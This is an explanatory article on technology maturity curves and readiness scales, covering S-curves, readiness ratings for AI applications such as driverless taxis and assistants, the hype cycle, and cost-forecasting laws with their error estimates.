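# Technology maturity curves and what narrow applications show about the pace of AI progress

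## What a technology maturity curve shows

A technology maturity curve is a graph of how a technology develops, from its first demonstration to its limit or to routine use. Once an application works, such as an aircraft that crosses an ocean or a program that writes usable code, engineers, investors and governments use these curves to judge how far along the underlying technology is and what comes next. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have the harder task of trying to judge, from what present systems do well, when AI will be able to do most kinds of intellectual work.

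Most of these graphs are S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off at a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, found that forecasters use S-curves more than any other growth curve. Drawing the same S for quite different quantities causes much confusion.

### Performance, adoption and readiness

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses "performance curve" for a plot of any measure of a technology's performance, such as cost, against any measure of experience, such as the number of units produced so far. Forecasters also plot performance against time or research spending, and the choice changes the curve's shape. If spending doubles every year, a technology can improve at a steady yearly pace even as each dollar brings less improvement.

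An adoption curve plots the share of possible users who use the technology. Readiness is separate from adoption and describes whether a given application can work dependably in its real setting. Engineers often grade readiness using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from an observed basic principle to a system with a record of real operation.

The supersonic airliner Concorde stood at different points on the three curves. It was fully ready, since it carried paying passengers on scheduled routes. It was also far faster than its rivals, reaching 2,010 km/h on a regular route in 1996. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as subsonic airliners, and the service lost money even with premium fares and heavy government subsidies for building the planes, as Ayres reported in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987). Supersonic travel never left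 the bottom of its adoption curve, although a forecaster who looked only at speed and readiness would have expected it to spread.

The curves do influence one another. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) hypothesizes that adoption takes off when a new technology becomes good enough for some customers, often when it matches the technology it would replace. If so, a smooth performance curve can lead to a sudden rise in use. Ayres's history of steel fits this idea. Making steel in bulk requires temperatures above about 1,540 °C, so raising a furnace from 1,300 to 1,350 °C brought little benefit, while going from 1,500 to 1,550 °C made a whole industry possible. Improvement can also slow adoption. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) cites studies arguing that buyers who expect a better version soon may wait for it.

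The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion in AI. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Building the next such model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A jump in the model's test scores is evidence about the invention, but not about whether the tool works or whether firms will want it.

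### The logistic function

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here x(t) is the level at time t, which could be a speed, a yield or a number of users, and L is the ceiling. The growth constant k sets how steeply the curve climbs. The inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, is at time t₀. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

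The same curve is easier to understand as a rule for the rate of growth:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L)

The term k·x alone would give exponential growth, in which the amount added rises in proportion to the amount already there. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. It is close to 1 at the start, so early growth is almost exponential, and it shrinks towards 0 as x nears L. Growth, the product of the two terms, is fastest when x is half of L.

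*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies this rule to power generation. Here x is the electricity that one technology supplies and L is total consumption, so x/L is the technology's share of supply. The paper's illustrative curve has a growth constant of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, which give the following path when time is measured in years.

| Level (ceiling = 100) | Years before (−) or after (+) the inflection point | Growth per year | Growth as a percentage of the level |
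|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −46 | 0.1 | 9.9% |
| 10 | −22 | 0.9 | 9.0% |
| 25 | −11 | 1.9 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 75 | +11 | 1.9 | 2.5% |
| 90 | +22 | 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 99 | +46 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

"Growth is slowing" can therefore mean that the percentage growth rate is falling, which happens from the start, or that the amount added each year is falling, which happens only after the halfway point. At a tenth of its ceiling, the technology still grows at 9% a year, compared with 10% for an exponential with the same constant. This small difference is one reason forecasters find the ceiling so hard to estimate from early data.

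The logistic curve is symmetrical, so its slowdown mirrors its take-off. Real technologies often do not behave that way, and the Gompertz curve, also popular with forecasters, drops the symmetry. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of adoption models, notes that its inflection point, where growth is fastest, comes earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling. If growth has just peaked, a logistic curve implies that as much growth lies ahead as behind, while a Gompertz curve implies about 1.7 times as much. Ayres also warned that most such formulas describe the shape of growth without deriving it from how people or firms behave, so a good fit does not by itself explain why the growth happened or why it should stop.

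### Why growth flattens

Ayres attributes the S shape to feedback. Early on, each advance makes the next one easier, because researchers share methods, measurements and basic knowledge. Later, the best ideas have been used and each further advance is harder.

Sometimes the obstacle is physical. A chemical process cannot yield more than the theoretical maximum for its reaction. Ayres used an example from the management consultant Richard Foster about two rival processes for making phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical. The process that started from naphthalene was more efficient at first, but the newer one, which started from orthoxylene, had a higher theoretical maximum and gained more from each unit of research.

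A technology can also run out of cheap improvements long before it reaches a limit set by the laws of nature. In Foster's figures for rayon tyre cord, which Ayres reproduced, the first $60 million of research raised performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25%, and the last $25 million by 5%. The gain per million dollars fell from about 13% to 1.7% to 0.2%. In petrol refining, sizeable gains continued but became much more expensive. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the yield from a barrel of crude. The next three major processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. Ayres conceded that such figures are scarce, because firms seldom publish what they spend on research, so the quantitative evidence for the pattern comes from a handful of industries.

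Adoption curves, by contrast, flatten because the technology runs out of new users. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to a count of home solar installations. The curve has its inflection point at the end of January 2023 and a ceiling of 118,600 installations, only 6% above the 112,086 in place by the end of May 2024. This ceiling describes household adoption under the prices and rules of the time, and a cheaper panel or a new subsidy could raise it. It is not evidence that solar panels have stopped improving.

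What could end a slowdown depends on its cause. More research money may revive a field that is short of ideas, but it does little for a product that everyone who wants it already owns. Test scores can also level off because of the test rather than the technology, since no AI system can score above 100%, however much it improves.

### Successive S-curves and the airspeed record

One technology may reach its limit while the function it serves keeps improving, because another technology takes over. The speed record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines is an example. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers raised the official record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 204 km/h in 1913 and 755 km/h in April 1939. At that speed, propellers were reaching a physical limit. *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) explains that a propeller loses efficiency rapidly once its tips turn faster than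 sound, and that its thrust falls as the aircraft speeds up.

Jets did not share that limit. A Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in November 1945, a Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h in 1956, and a Lockheed SR-71 set the present record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976. The speed curve for piston-engined aircraft stayed flat. The fastest of them in level flight reached 855 km/h in 2017, a gain of 13% in 78 years, while the overall record had grown almost fivefold.

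*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten (sigmoids are S-shaped curves), describes the record as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The essay calls the last generation ramjets, which is loose, since the SR-71 flew on turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed, but its interpretation still holds. A forecaster who extended the propeller curve in 1939 would have predicted propeller speeds correctly but badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become.

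The opposite mistake, assuming that the overall trend will continue, is just as easy to make. Anyone who extended the overall record in 1976 would have predicted speeds that no such aircraft has reached in the fifty years since. The essay attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. A chain of S-curves keeps rising only if someone finds the next technology and someone pays for it, and a smooth past record doesn't guarantee that either will happen.

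Forecasters can sometimes predict that a new technology will replace an old one. According to *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010), engineers understood that propellers would fail as cruising speeds approached the speed of sound, so they developed turboprops, rockets, jets and turbofans to get round the problem. The replacement was incomplete, and turboprops still fly short routes. But a successor can start out behind the technology it replaces, as the orthoxylene process did. Comparing the two processes at that point would have favoured the older one, even though it had less room to improve.

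How mature a technology looks also depends on what is measured. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, found that operating cost per passenger mile kept falling with each successive transport aircraft, as increases in speed and passenger capacity let each aircraft do more work. A curve based only on top speed would leave out much of that progress.

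### Narrow applications and general capability

A narrow application is either a system or a use of a general system that people judge on one bounded kind of task. General capability is the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work, including work that nobody prepared the system for. A forecaster can draw different conclusions from the two kinds of narrow application.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a special-purpose system that could not translate a sentence or book a flight. For most of the history of computing, applications were special-purpose and matured separately. By the time Ayres wrote in 1987, computers were running airline reservations and controlling oil refineries, but the best chess programs still lost to the best human players. No satisfactory program for translating between English and Russian had reached the public, some thirty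 years after IBM began work on one. Because programmers had to build each system afresh, a mature application showed that its method worked for its own task but gave little indication of how mature the next application would be.

*AI as Normal Technology* gives AI code editors as an example of a product built on large language models. The same model can also be used in a legal research tool. When a better model improves the editor, the legal tool may improve too, even if no lawyer or programmer has worked on it. Success at coding is therefore partly evidence about the underlying model, which many applications share.

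The editor's success is only partly evidence of progress in general models, because the editor has components of its own. Programming also has an advantage that other work lacks, because software can run a piece of code and report whether it fails, and no comparable check exists for a legal argument. Developers further blur the line between general and narrow progress when they train a general model intensively on one kind of task. What a narrow success shows therefore depends on how much of it would carry over to other work. A product's failure is also weak evidence about the model it uses. Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not reveal whether the products built on it are useful, and a poor product may likewise reflect poor design around a capable model.

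Using a working application to forecast a date for general capability takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them affects the date. The forecaster rates how mature the application is, chooses a measure of performance and fits a curve to it. The forecaster then tries to generalise from narrow tasks to wider ability, and checks the test results against real use. The forecaster can project the trend to a date only after these steps, and can later compare the forecast with what happened.

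## Rating how mature an application is

Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to establish how mature an application is now. Forecasters usually do this with the scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, NASA began developing the scale in the 1970s to judge technologies for use in space and formalised the present nine levels in the 1990s. The US Air Force and the European Space Agency later adopted the scale, and the European Commission adapted its wording for research grants.

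### The nine levels

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, set out the evidence that each level requires. In outline:

| Level | What the developers have done | Setting | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Laboratory | Papers on the principles |
| 2 | Proposed a practical application | Laboratory | Papers on possible uses, perhaps without proof |
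| 3 | Tested separate elements of the technology | Laboratory | Measurements that check the predictions |
| 4 | Joined the basic components and made them work together | Laboratory | Test results from a rough version |
| 5 | Tested the components with realistic supporting elements | Simulated conditions | Components that work in those conditions |
| 6 | Demonstrated a representative prototype | Simulated conditions | Test results for the prototype |
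| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype where people will use it | Real operation | Trials in, for example, a working clinic |
| 8 | Finished the system and shown that it meets its requirements | Real operation | Final tests and any certificate that regulators demand |
| 9 | Put the finished system to actual use | Real operation | Records of its performance in service |

To reach NASA's level 9, a system must be the final product, operate in its actual environment, and have documented results showing that it met its requirements there.

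The levels mainly track where a technology has worked and are a poor measure of how impressive it is. A program that outperforms doctors on a set of stored X-rays may be at level 4, while a robot vacuum cleaner that often gets stuck is at level 9.

### Why AI strains the scale

A technique that is ready for one setting may not be ready for a wider one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that driverless trains already run on some underground lines and at airports, but that does not make them ready for railways in general. Two engineers could give driverless trains very different ratings and both be right if they had different railways in mind.

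The designers of a rocket valve know the pressures and temperatures it must withstand, but Hobbs and colleagues note that autonomous systems have to act appropriately in a wide range of circumstances that nobody has fully listed. Engineers can track the size, weight and power consumption of ordinary space hardware as it matures, but they have to judge an autonomous system by its decisions. The older scale also assumed a human operator with values and a sense of context. Hobbs and colleagues therefore proposed a scale with two dimensions, readiness and trust, for systems that take over some of the operator's authority.

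Software updates also make maturity harder to rate. NASA qualifies a design once, however many units it builds, as long as the design stays the same. AI developers often retrain a model or replace it with a newer one, and after each change raters have to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

Test scores don't settle how mature an application is either. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that is right 70% of the time on a benchmark. That might be good enough for some uses, but if the errors fall mostly on one kind of picture, such as blurred ones, the system isn't ready for any use that depends on those pictures. They suggest counting a benchmark score as proof of readiness only if it is much higher, perhaps 99%.

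### Rating readiness at each level of generality

*Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), by the same three researchers, proposed getting around the problem by rating a technology separately at several levels of generality instead of giving it one rating. The researchers plotted these ratings on what they called a readiness-vs-generality chart.

Their 2020 report explains the procedure. The raters first arrange versions of a technology from narrow to general, so that each version includes everything the previous one could do. For each version they then look for the highest readiness level that any company or research team has reached. They use the best performer rather than the average because competitors copy digital techniques quickly. A panel of sixteen specialists reviewed the ratings, and the researchers gave a range where the evidence was unclear.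 Some of the 2020 results were:

| Technology | Narrow version | Wider version | Most general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-cleaning robots | One task, such as vacuuming: 9 | One task that involves handling varied objects, such as folding laundry: 3 | Many chores by the same robot: 1 |
| Transport scheduling | One kind of transport, with all information known beforehand: 9 | The same, with live changes: 9 | Several kinds of transport planned together: 3–7 |
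| Negotiation agents | Fixed rules and similar opponents: 9 | Changing rules: 3–5 | Opponents with varied and shifting motives, including people: 1–3 |
| Virtual assistants | Set written questions on one subject: 9 | Spoken questions on many subjects: 7–9 | Open-ended conversation, with an assistant that learns routines and anticipates needs: 1–3 |

In every row, readiness is highest for the narrow version and lowest for the most general one. The researchers thought a gentle decline was promising and a steep drop suggested a need for new fundamental research. But the raters decide where one level of generality ends and the next begins. As the researchers acknowledged, splitting a level into two or three smaller ones can turn a steep drop into a gentle slope even though the technology hasn't changed. The individual ratings are therefore more informative than the shape of the curve.

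They also warned that the scale can distort research. A funder who asks for a high readiness level gives applicants a reason to solve a simplified version of the problem in one carefully chosen setting. The project may reach that level with a method that doesn't work in any other setting.

These ratings are now out of date, especially the one for virtual assistants. *AI Watch*, a second edition of the report (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), still put the most general assistants at levels 1 to 3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and conversation on almost any subject became a consumer product. By the report's definitions, that part of the most general version has reached level 9. Anticipating a user's needs, which the raters had put in the same category, has less clearly reached that level, so a single rating no longer fits the whole category.

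Progress did not follow the order of the chart either. When ChatGPT appeared, it could discuss almost anything but could not set an alarm or play a song, which less general assistants could already do. A forecaster who expected developers to finish each level before reaching the next would have expected the next advance at the wrong level.

### Scales built for machine learning

In 2022, Alexander Lavin and colleagues instead rewrote the levels for machine learning, in which systems learn from data. Their scale runs from 0 to 9, as Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) explain in *RAIL*. At level 2, a method works on benchmarks or simulated data. At level 4, developers have replaced tidy research data with noisy real-world data. At level 5, the model works as one part of a larger process, and researchers hand it over to the people who will build the product. Many applied projects fail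 at this handover.

Lavin and colleagues also require a panel from several disciplines to review a project before it can advance, and they allow a project to return to an earlier level if it runs into trouble. They rate a whole system at the level of its least mature essential part. At level 9, a team must launch the system and then watch for changes in the incoming data and for declining performance.

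In August 2026 Vasquez and colleagues combined this scale with the European ratings by generality and with a third method, which rates a project's data and other foundations separately. Their unified scale has nine levels, which they assign from a written description of the work. Most of it follows the table of NASA's levels above, but three rules make it stricter:

- The rating applies to the scope that the description claims. Evidence from a narrow setting earns a broad claim a lower level.
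- Plans do not count, and neither does the maturity of a ready-made component. A new product does not reach level 9 because it uses a language model that millions of people already use.
- An admitted weakness can cap the rating, however good the experiments are. Unclear legal rights to the data, for example, limit a project to level 4.

RAIL, their classifier, applies the scale with a group of language-model agents. One agent reads the description and proposes a level from the evidence. Six others each check one foundation of the project: how well it defines its goal, whether the data exist, the quality of the data, the right to use them, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the learning method. An ordinary program then takes the lowest number:

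rating = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level that the evidence supports, and c₁ to c₆ are the caps from the six checks. Each cap is 9 if the agent finds no stated problem, and 6 or 4 if it finds one, depending on how serious the problem is. The last term, ρ, is 7 if the product needs official approval but none is mentioned, and 9 otherwise. A final agent reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

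One thesis in their test, on detecting tomatoes, illustrates the rule. The evidence supported level 5, but the agent responsible for data quality set a cap of 4 because the student admitted that the real validation images were unevenly spread across categories. The thesis therefore received a 4, the lowest number. When the same language model judged the whole thesis at once, it missed the problem and gave the thesis a 5.

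### How well RAIL did

Vasquez and colleagues used the same language model to rate each of ten master's and doctoral theses in four ways. The average rating was 4.7 on the original readiness scale, applied in one step, and 6.2 on the European version for AI. On the unified scale, the average was 4.7 in one step and 4.5 with RAIL's group of agents.

Using the European version, the model put six of the ten theses at level 7. That level means a prototype in real operation, which is implausible for student research. It gave one thesis a 7 because an algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, even though it noted that one object was little evidence of wider use. RAIL gave the same thesis a 5.

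This is some evidence that separate checks keep a language model from overrating a thesis because of one good result. We can't tell whether RAIL's ratings are correct, because no human experts had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have shown how the methods agree and differ. The sample came from one institution. RAIL changed only two of the ten ratings that the unified scale had produced in one step, and it took about six times as long, at 131 seconds per thesis. Vasquez and colleagues also cite an earlier automatic assistant that was compared with experts on eight prototypes. It matched the expert rating for four and came within one level for three more.

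The rule that silence carries no penalty also has a weakness. It keeps the agents from inventing problems, but a student who admits to a flaw in the data may get a lower rating than one who leaves it out. This is a serious limitation for a forecaster reading company announcements.

### Driverless taxis at three levels of generality

Driverless taxis show how much a rating depends on scope. Engineers commonly describe automated driving using six levels defined by the standards body SAE International. At level 4, a system drives itself and no one is expected to take over, but only under specified conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or weather. At level 5, it drives without such limits.

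These levels describe who does the driving but not the range of conditions in which the system can operate. A taxi confined to one suburb and a taxi that could work in any city would both be at SAE level 4. The level of a single feature can also change with conditions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could operate at SAE level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain, fog or snow.

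In 2022 they rated SAE level 4 systems as a group at TRLs 4 to 7, most often 5. That was cautious, since they also reported that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Under the original rule of rating the best performer, the narrow version of the technology arguably already deserved more than a 7.

Splitting the task into three scopes shows its maturity in 2026 more clearly. The 2026 ratings below are unofficial judgements on the nine-level scale.

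| Scope | Main evidence | 2022 rating | 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that a company has mapped and already serves | Years of paid public service without a driver | 4–7, for all SAE level 4 systems | 9 |
| Any city, without special preparation | Service in several cities, after preparation in each | No separate rating | 6 |
| Any road, in any weather | Simulation and trials under limited conditions | 4, tentatively | 4 |

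Waymo now carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in several mapped American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This is the finished service in its real setting, so it meets the description of level 9.

The rating does not prove that the cars are safer than human drivers. Proving that requires comparing crash rates on similar roads, and for the rarest and worst crashes it takes a very large number of miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average three fatal crashes in 300 million miles and have about a 5% chance of having none. An operator therefore needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no worse. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. If the operator changes the software during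 this period, it also has to argue that the earlier miles still count.

An application can lose a level 9 rating. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The 2020 report had noted that general use may reveal safety problems that force a system out of service and return the technology to a lower level.

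The wider claim is that the same system could start work in any city, even one where nobody had prepared for it. Success in several cities is good evidence that the technique transfers, and it puts the claim well beyond the laboratory. But companies have mapped each city and tested their systems there before opening. That preparation is an essential part of the system, and it has not yet been done for most cities. Level 7 would require a working prototype in a city without it, so 6 is the more defensible rating. Someone who thinks the preparation has become routine could argue for a 7.

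The rating for a self-driving car that can handle any road in any weather depends partly on how that ability is defined. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered SAE level 5 somewhat ill-defined, because it differs from level 4 only in the range of conditions the system can handle, and they found it hard to accept that this range could be unlimited. They instead used the conditions a typical skilled driver handles, including darkness, complex roads and moderately bad weather. They then counted large-scale simulation as laboratory testing, which gave a tentative rating of 4. Self-driving taxi services that keep to chosen areas don't justify a higher rating, because their operators avoid the conditions that make driving anywhere difficult.

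So in 2026 driverless taxis are a finished product, while automated driving in general is still in development. A forecaster who applies the 9 from the first row of the table to the last row overlooks most of the work that remains.

### The hype cycle

The Gartner hype cycle is perhaps the best-known maturity curve in business, but it tracks expectations rather than readiness. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced it in 1995. In her model, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations climb to an inflated peak, then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint. Expectations recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and the technology finally enters mainstream use.

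Gartner's hype cycle does not hold up well as a general rule, though many people recognise it. Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed the research on it in 2016 and found inconsistent support. In the same year, Michael Mullany went through Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards. He found that few technologies had passed through an identifiable cycle, and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies early in their adoption.

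In 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the full sequence, from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many spread without that cycle of excitement and disappointment. Of the technologies that did disappoint, about six in ten never recovered. An investor who buys into a disappointing technology because recovery comes next on the curve is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

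A recovery in expectations would not prove that the technology had improved. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in 2026 that expectations can rise, fall and recover solely because people respond to one another's opinions. If they are right, the shape of the curve cannot be used to judge how mature a technology is. Scepticism about AI is compatible with any readiness level from 1 to 9.

### Position and speed

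Readiness levels are better grounded than the hype cycle because they rest on evidence about the technology itself. But they measure how mature a technology is, not how fast it is maturing. In 2022, open-ended assistants were rated at levels 1 to 3 and robots that could do many household chores at level 1. Both looked like distant research problems, yet open-ended conversation reached the public that same year, which a forecaster would have had no reason to expect from the ratings.

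Past ratings give some idea of how quickly applications mature. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reconstructed the history of assistants that answer spoken questions on many subjects, placing them at levels 1 to 3 in the 1990s, 3 to 7 in the 2000s and 7 to 9 in the 2010s, so the rise took more than twenty years. Other technologies have matured much faster. Google's researchers published the language model BERT in 2018, and Google's search engine was using it about a year later.

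Even a series of ratings can mislead. The rating for driving on any road rose from levels 1–3 in the 2020 report to level 4 in 2022, but part of that rise came from defining the task more clearly and counting simulation as a laboratory test. The steps are also unequal, so averaging them into a yearly rate makes little sense. Moving from level 3 to 4 may take a scientific discovery, while moving from 7 to 8 may take only a regulator's approval, and a product may reach level 9 years before most of its users adopt it. To estimate speed, a forecaster needs a quantity with a consistent unit, such as cost or error rate, measured the same way at several dates.

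## Fitting a growth curve and estimating its error

A consistent unit does not help much if the scale has a maximum. AI progress is usually recorded as test scores, which must level off near 100% even if the technology keeps improving. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress is slowing has to account for this limit before fitting any curve.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) charted yearly gains on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns, and as evidence against the idea that AI will soon speed up its own improvement.

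The gains would have shrunk anyway, because a model that scored 60% and then gained 16.1 points every year would pass 100% in the third year. One way to avoid this problem is to convert the score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. If a model's log-odds rise by one unit a year from a starting score of 50%, its scores run 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 1 even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Similarly, going from 84% to 92% halves the error rate, and so does going from 96% to 98%, though the first gain is four times as large in points.

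This shows that MMLU points can't settle whether AI progress was steady from 2021 to 2025, but it doesn't prove that progress was steady. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix this problem very close to the top of the scale, where a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can decide the score.

El Louadi's comparison with spending has the same weakness, since the return on a dollar depends on the units used to measure it. Another chart in the paper plots the error models make when predicting text, and shows smooth progress with no break. But El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power and a published formula that links computing power to error, so it would have stayed smooth even if real models had stopped following the formula.

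Cost per unit, speed and the length of task that an AI system can complete have no built-in maximum, so a slowdown in any of them is more likely to be real. However, the unit itself can change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use price records for television sets, which became far better, so the price of "one television" understates the progress. They also point out that making coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer raised their cost, which looks like a technology getting worse on a chart of cost alone.

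### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters have generalised his prediction into a rule about cost:

cost(t) = cost(0) · e^(μt)

Here t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. With μ = −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The rule's only input is time, so it assumes that nothing else affects the pace of progress.

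Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes:

cost = c · Q^ω

Q is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative constant. Every doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^ω. If ω is −0.32, for example, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

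Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ω·r. For example, if a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and each doubling takes two years, its price falls about 11% a year, so its price history alone would fit Moore's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well such rules predict. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They backtested each rule by fitting it to the data up to a past date, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual rather than cumulative production, and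 two rules that combined several causes.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The rule based on annual production, in which progress comes from economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. With so few data points per technology, the extra term mostly captured noise. Choosing a curve because it best fits the historical data carries the same risk.

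Forecast errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the easiest to forecast.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed nearly equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found that Wright's law should do better only when production grows unevenly. If production surges in some years and stalls in others, a forecaster can check whether costs follow it. When production grows steadily, time and experience rise together, so the forecaster can't tell which one costs are following.

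Lafond and colleagues' test somewhat favors Wright's law because it assumes that the forecaster already knows future production, which in practice also has to be forecast. They therefore prefer Moore's law for a business-as-usual forecast of costs at a given date. Wright's law is more useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if it paid for more production, but only if production causes costs to fall. Falling costs may instead cause some of the growth in production, because cheaper products sell more. Lafond and colleagues also cite research in which costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

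### How error grows with distance

A forecast of "10% cheaper every year" is of little use without some idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this. They start from a version of Moore's law called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost. Each year y changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n. The shocks have standard deviation K. A K of 0.15 means that in a typical year, costs end up around 15% above or below what the drift alone would give.

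Most earlier forecasters had instead drawn the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extended it. On that model, a bad year is a temporary departure and the cost should soon return to the line, whereas on a random walk the setback is permanent and progress resumes from the new level. When Nagy and colleagues extended a straight line through solar electricity costs up to 2009, their forecast began with a sharp drop the next year, because recent costs had risen above the line. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that starting there gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

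Their forecasting method is very simple. They take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest value. The expected squared error when forecasting τ years ahead is then:

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of progress exactly. The second term, τ²/m, comes from estimating that rate from a short record. A small mistake in the rate has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for twenty years ahead, and more past data make the mistake smaller. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so beyond that horizon, error in the estimated rate contributes more than future shocks.

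The table applies the formula with K = 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels. A typical error of 2 means the actual cost will often be double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past yearly changes | Typical error with 20 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.8 |
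| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.6 |

These figures hold only if the forecaster knows K. An estimate of K from only five yearly changes is rough, so Farmer and Lafond widen the range further.

### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, milk and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Using six years of data at a time, they made every forecast the records allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all.

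The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as expected. A good or bad year tended to affect the next one, so Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries part of each shock forward. With 63% carried over, the predicted errors matched the real ones well across almost the whole range, but they had chosen 63% to produce that match. Estimating the share directly from the cost records gave only about 25%, and they acknowledged that the records were too short for a precise estimate.

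Forecasts from 16 yearly changes were better than forecasts from 4, 8 or 12, by about as much as they should be if the rate of progress were constant. If the older data had been misleading, the shorter records would have given better forecasts. Technologies that improved quickly were also harder to predict. Transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24, while both figures for milk were 0.02. Forecasts that extend a very fast trend should therefore have wide error bars, even if the trend is real.

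In the longest-range forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted. The evidence for this is thin because few records were long enough to test it, and forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no detectable bias. But slower progress is what we would expect if some technologies were approaching limits.

The backtest is less informative about new technologies because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies had improved. The 13 they left out include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known to leave them out. So the test measures how well past rates predict future costs for technologies that got cheaper over the whole period.

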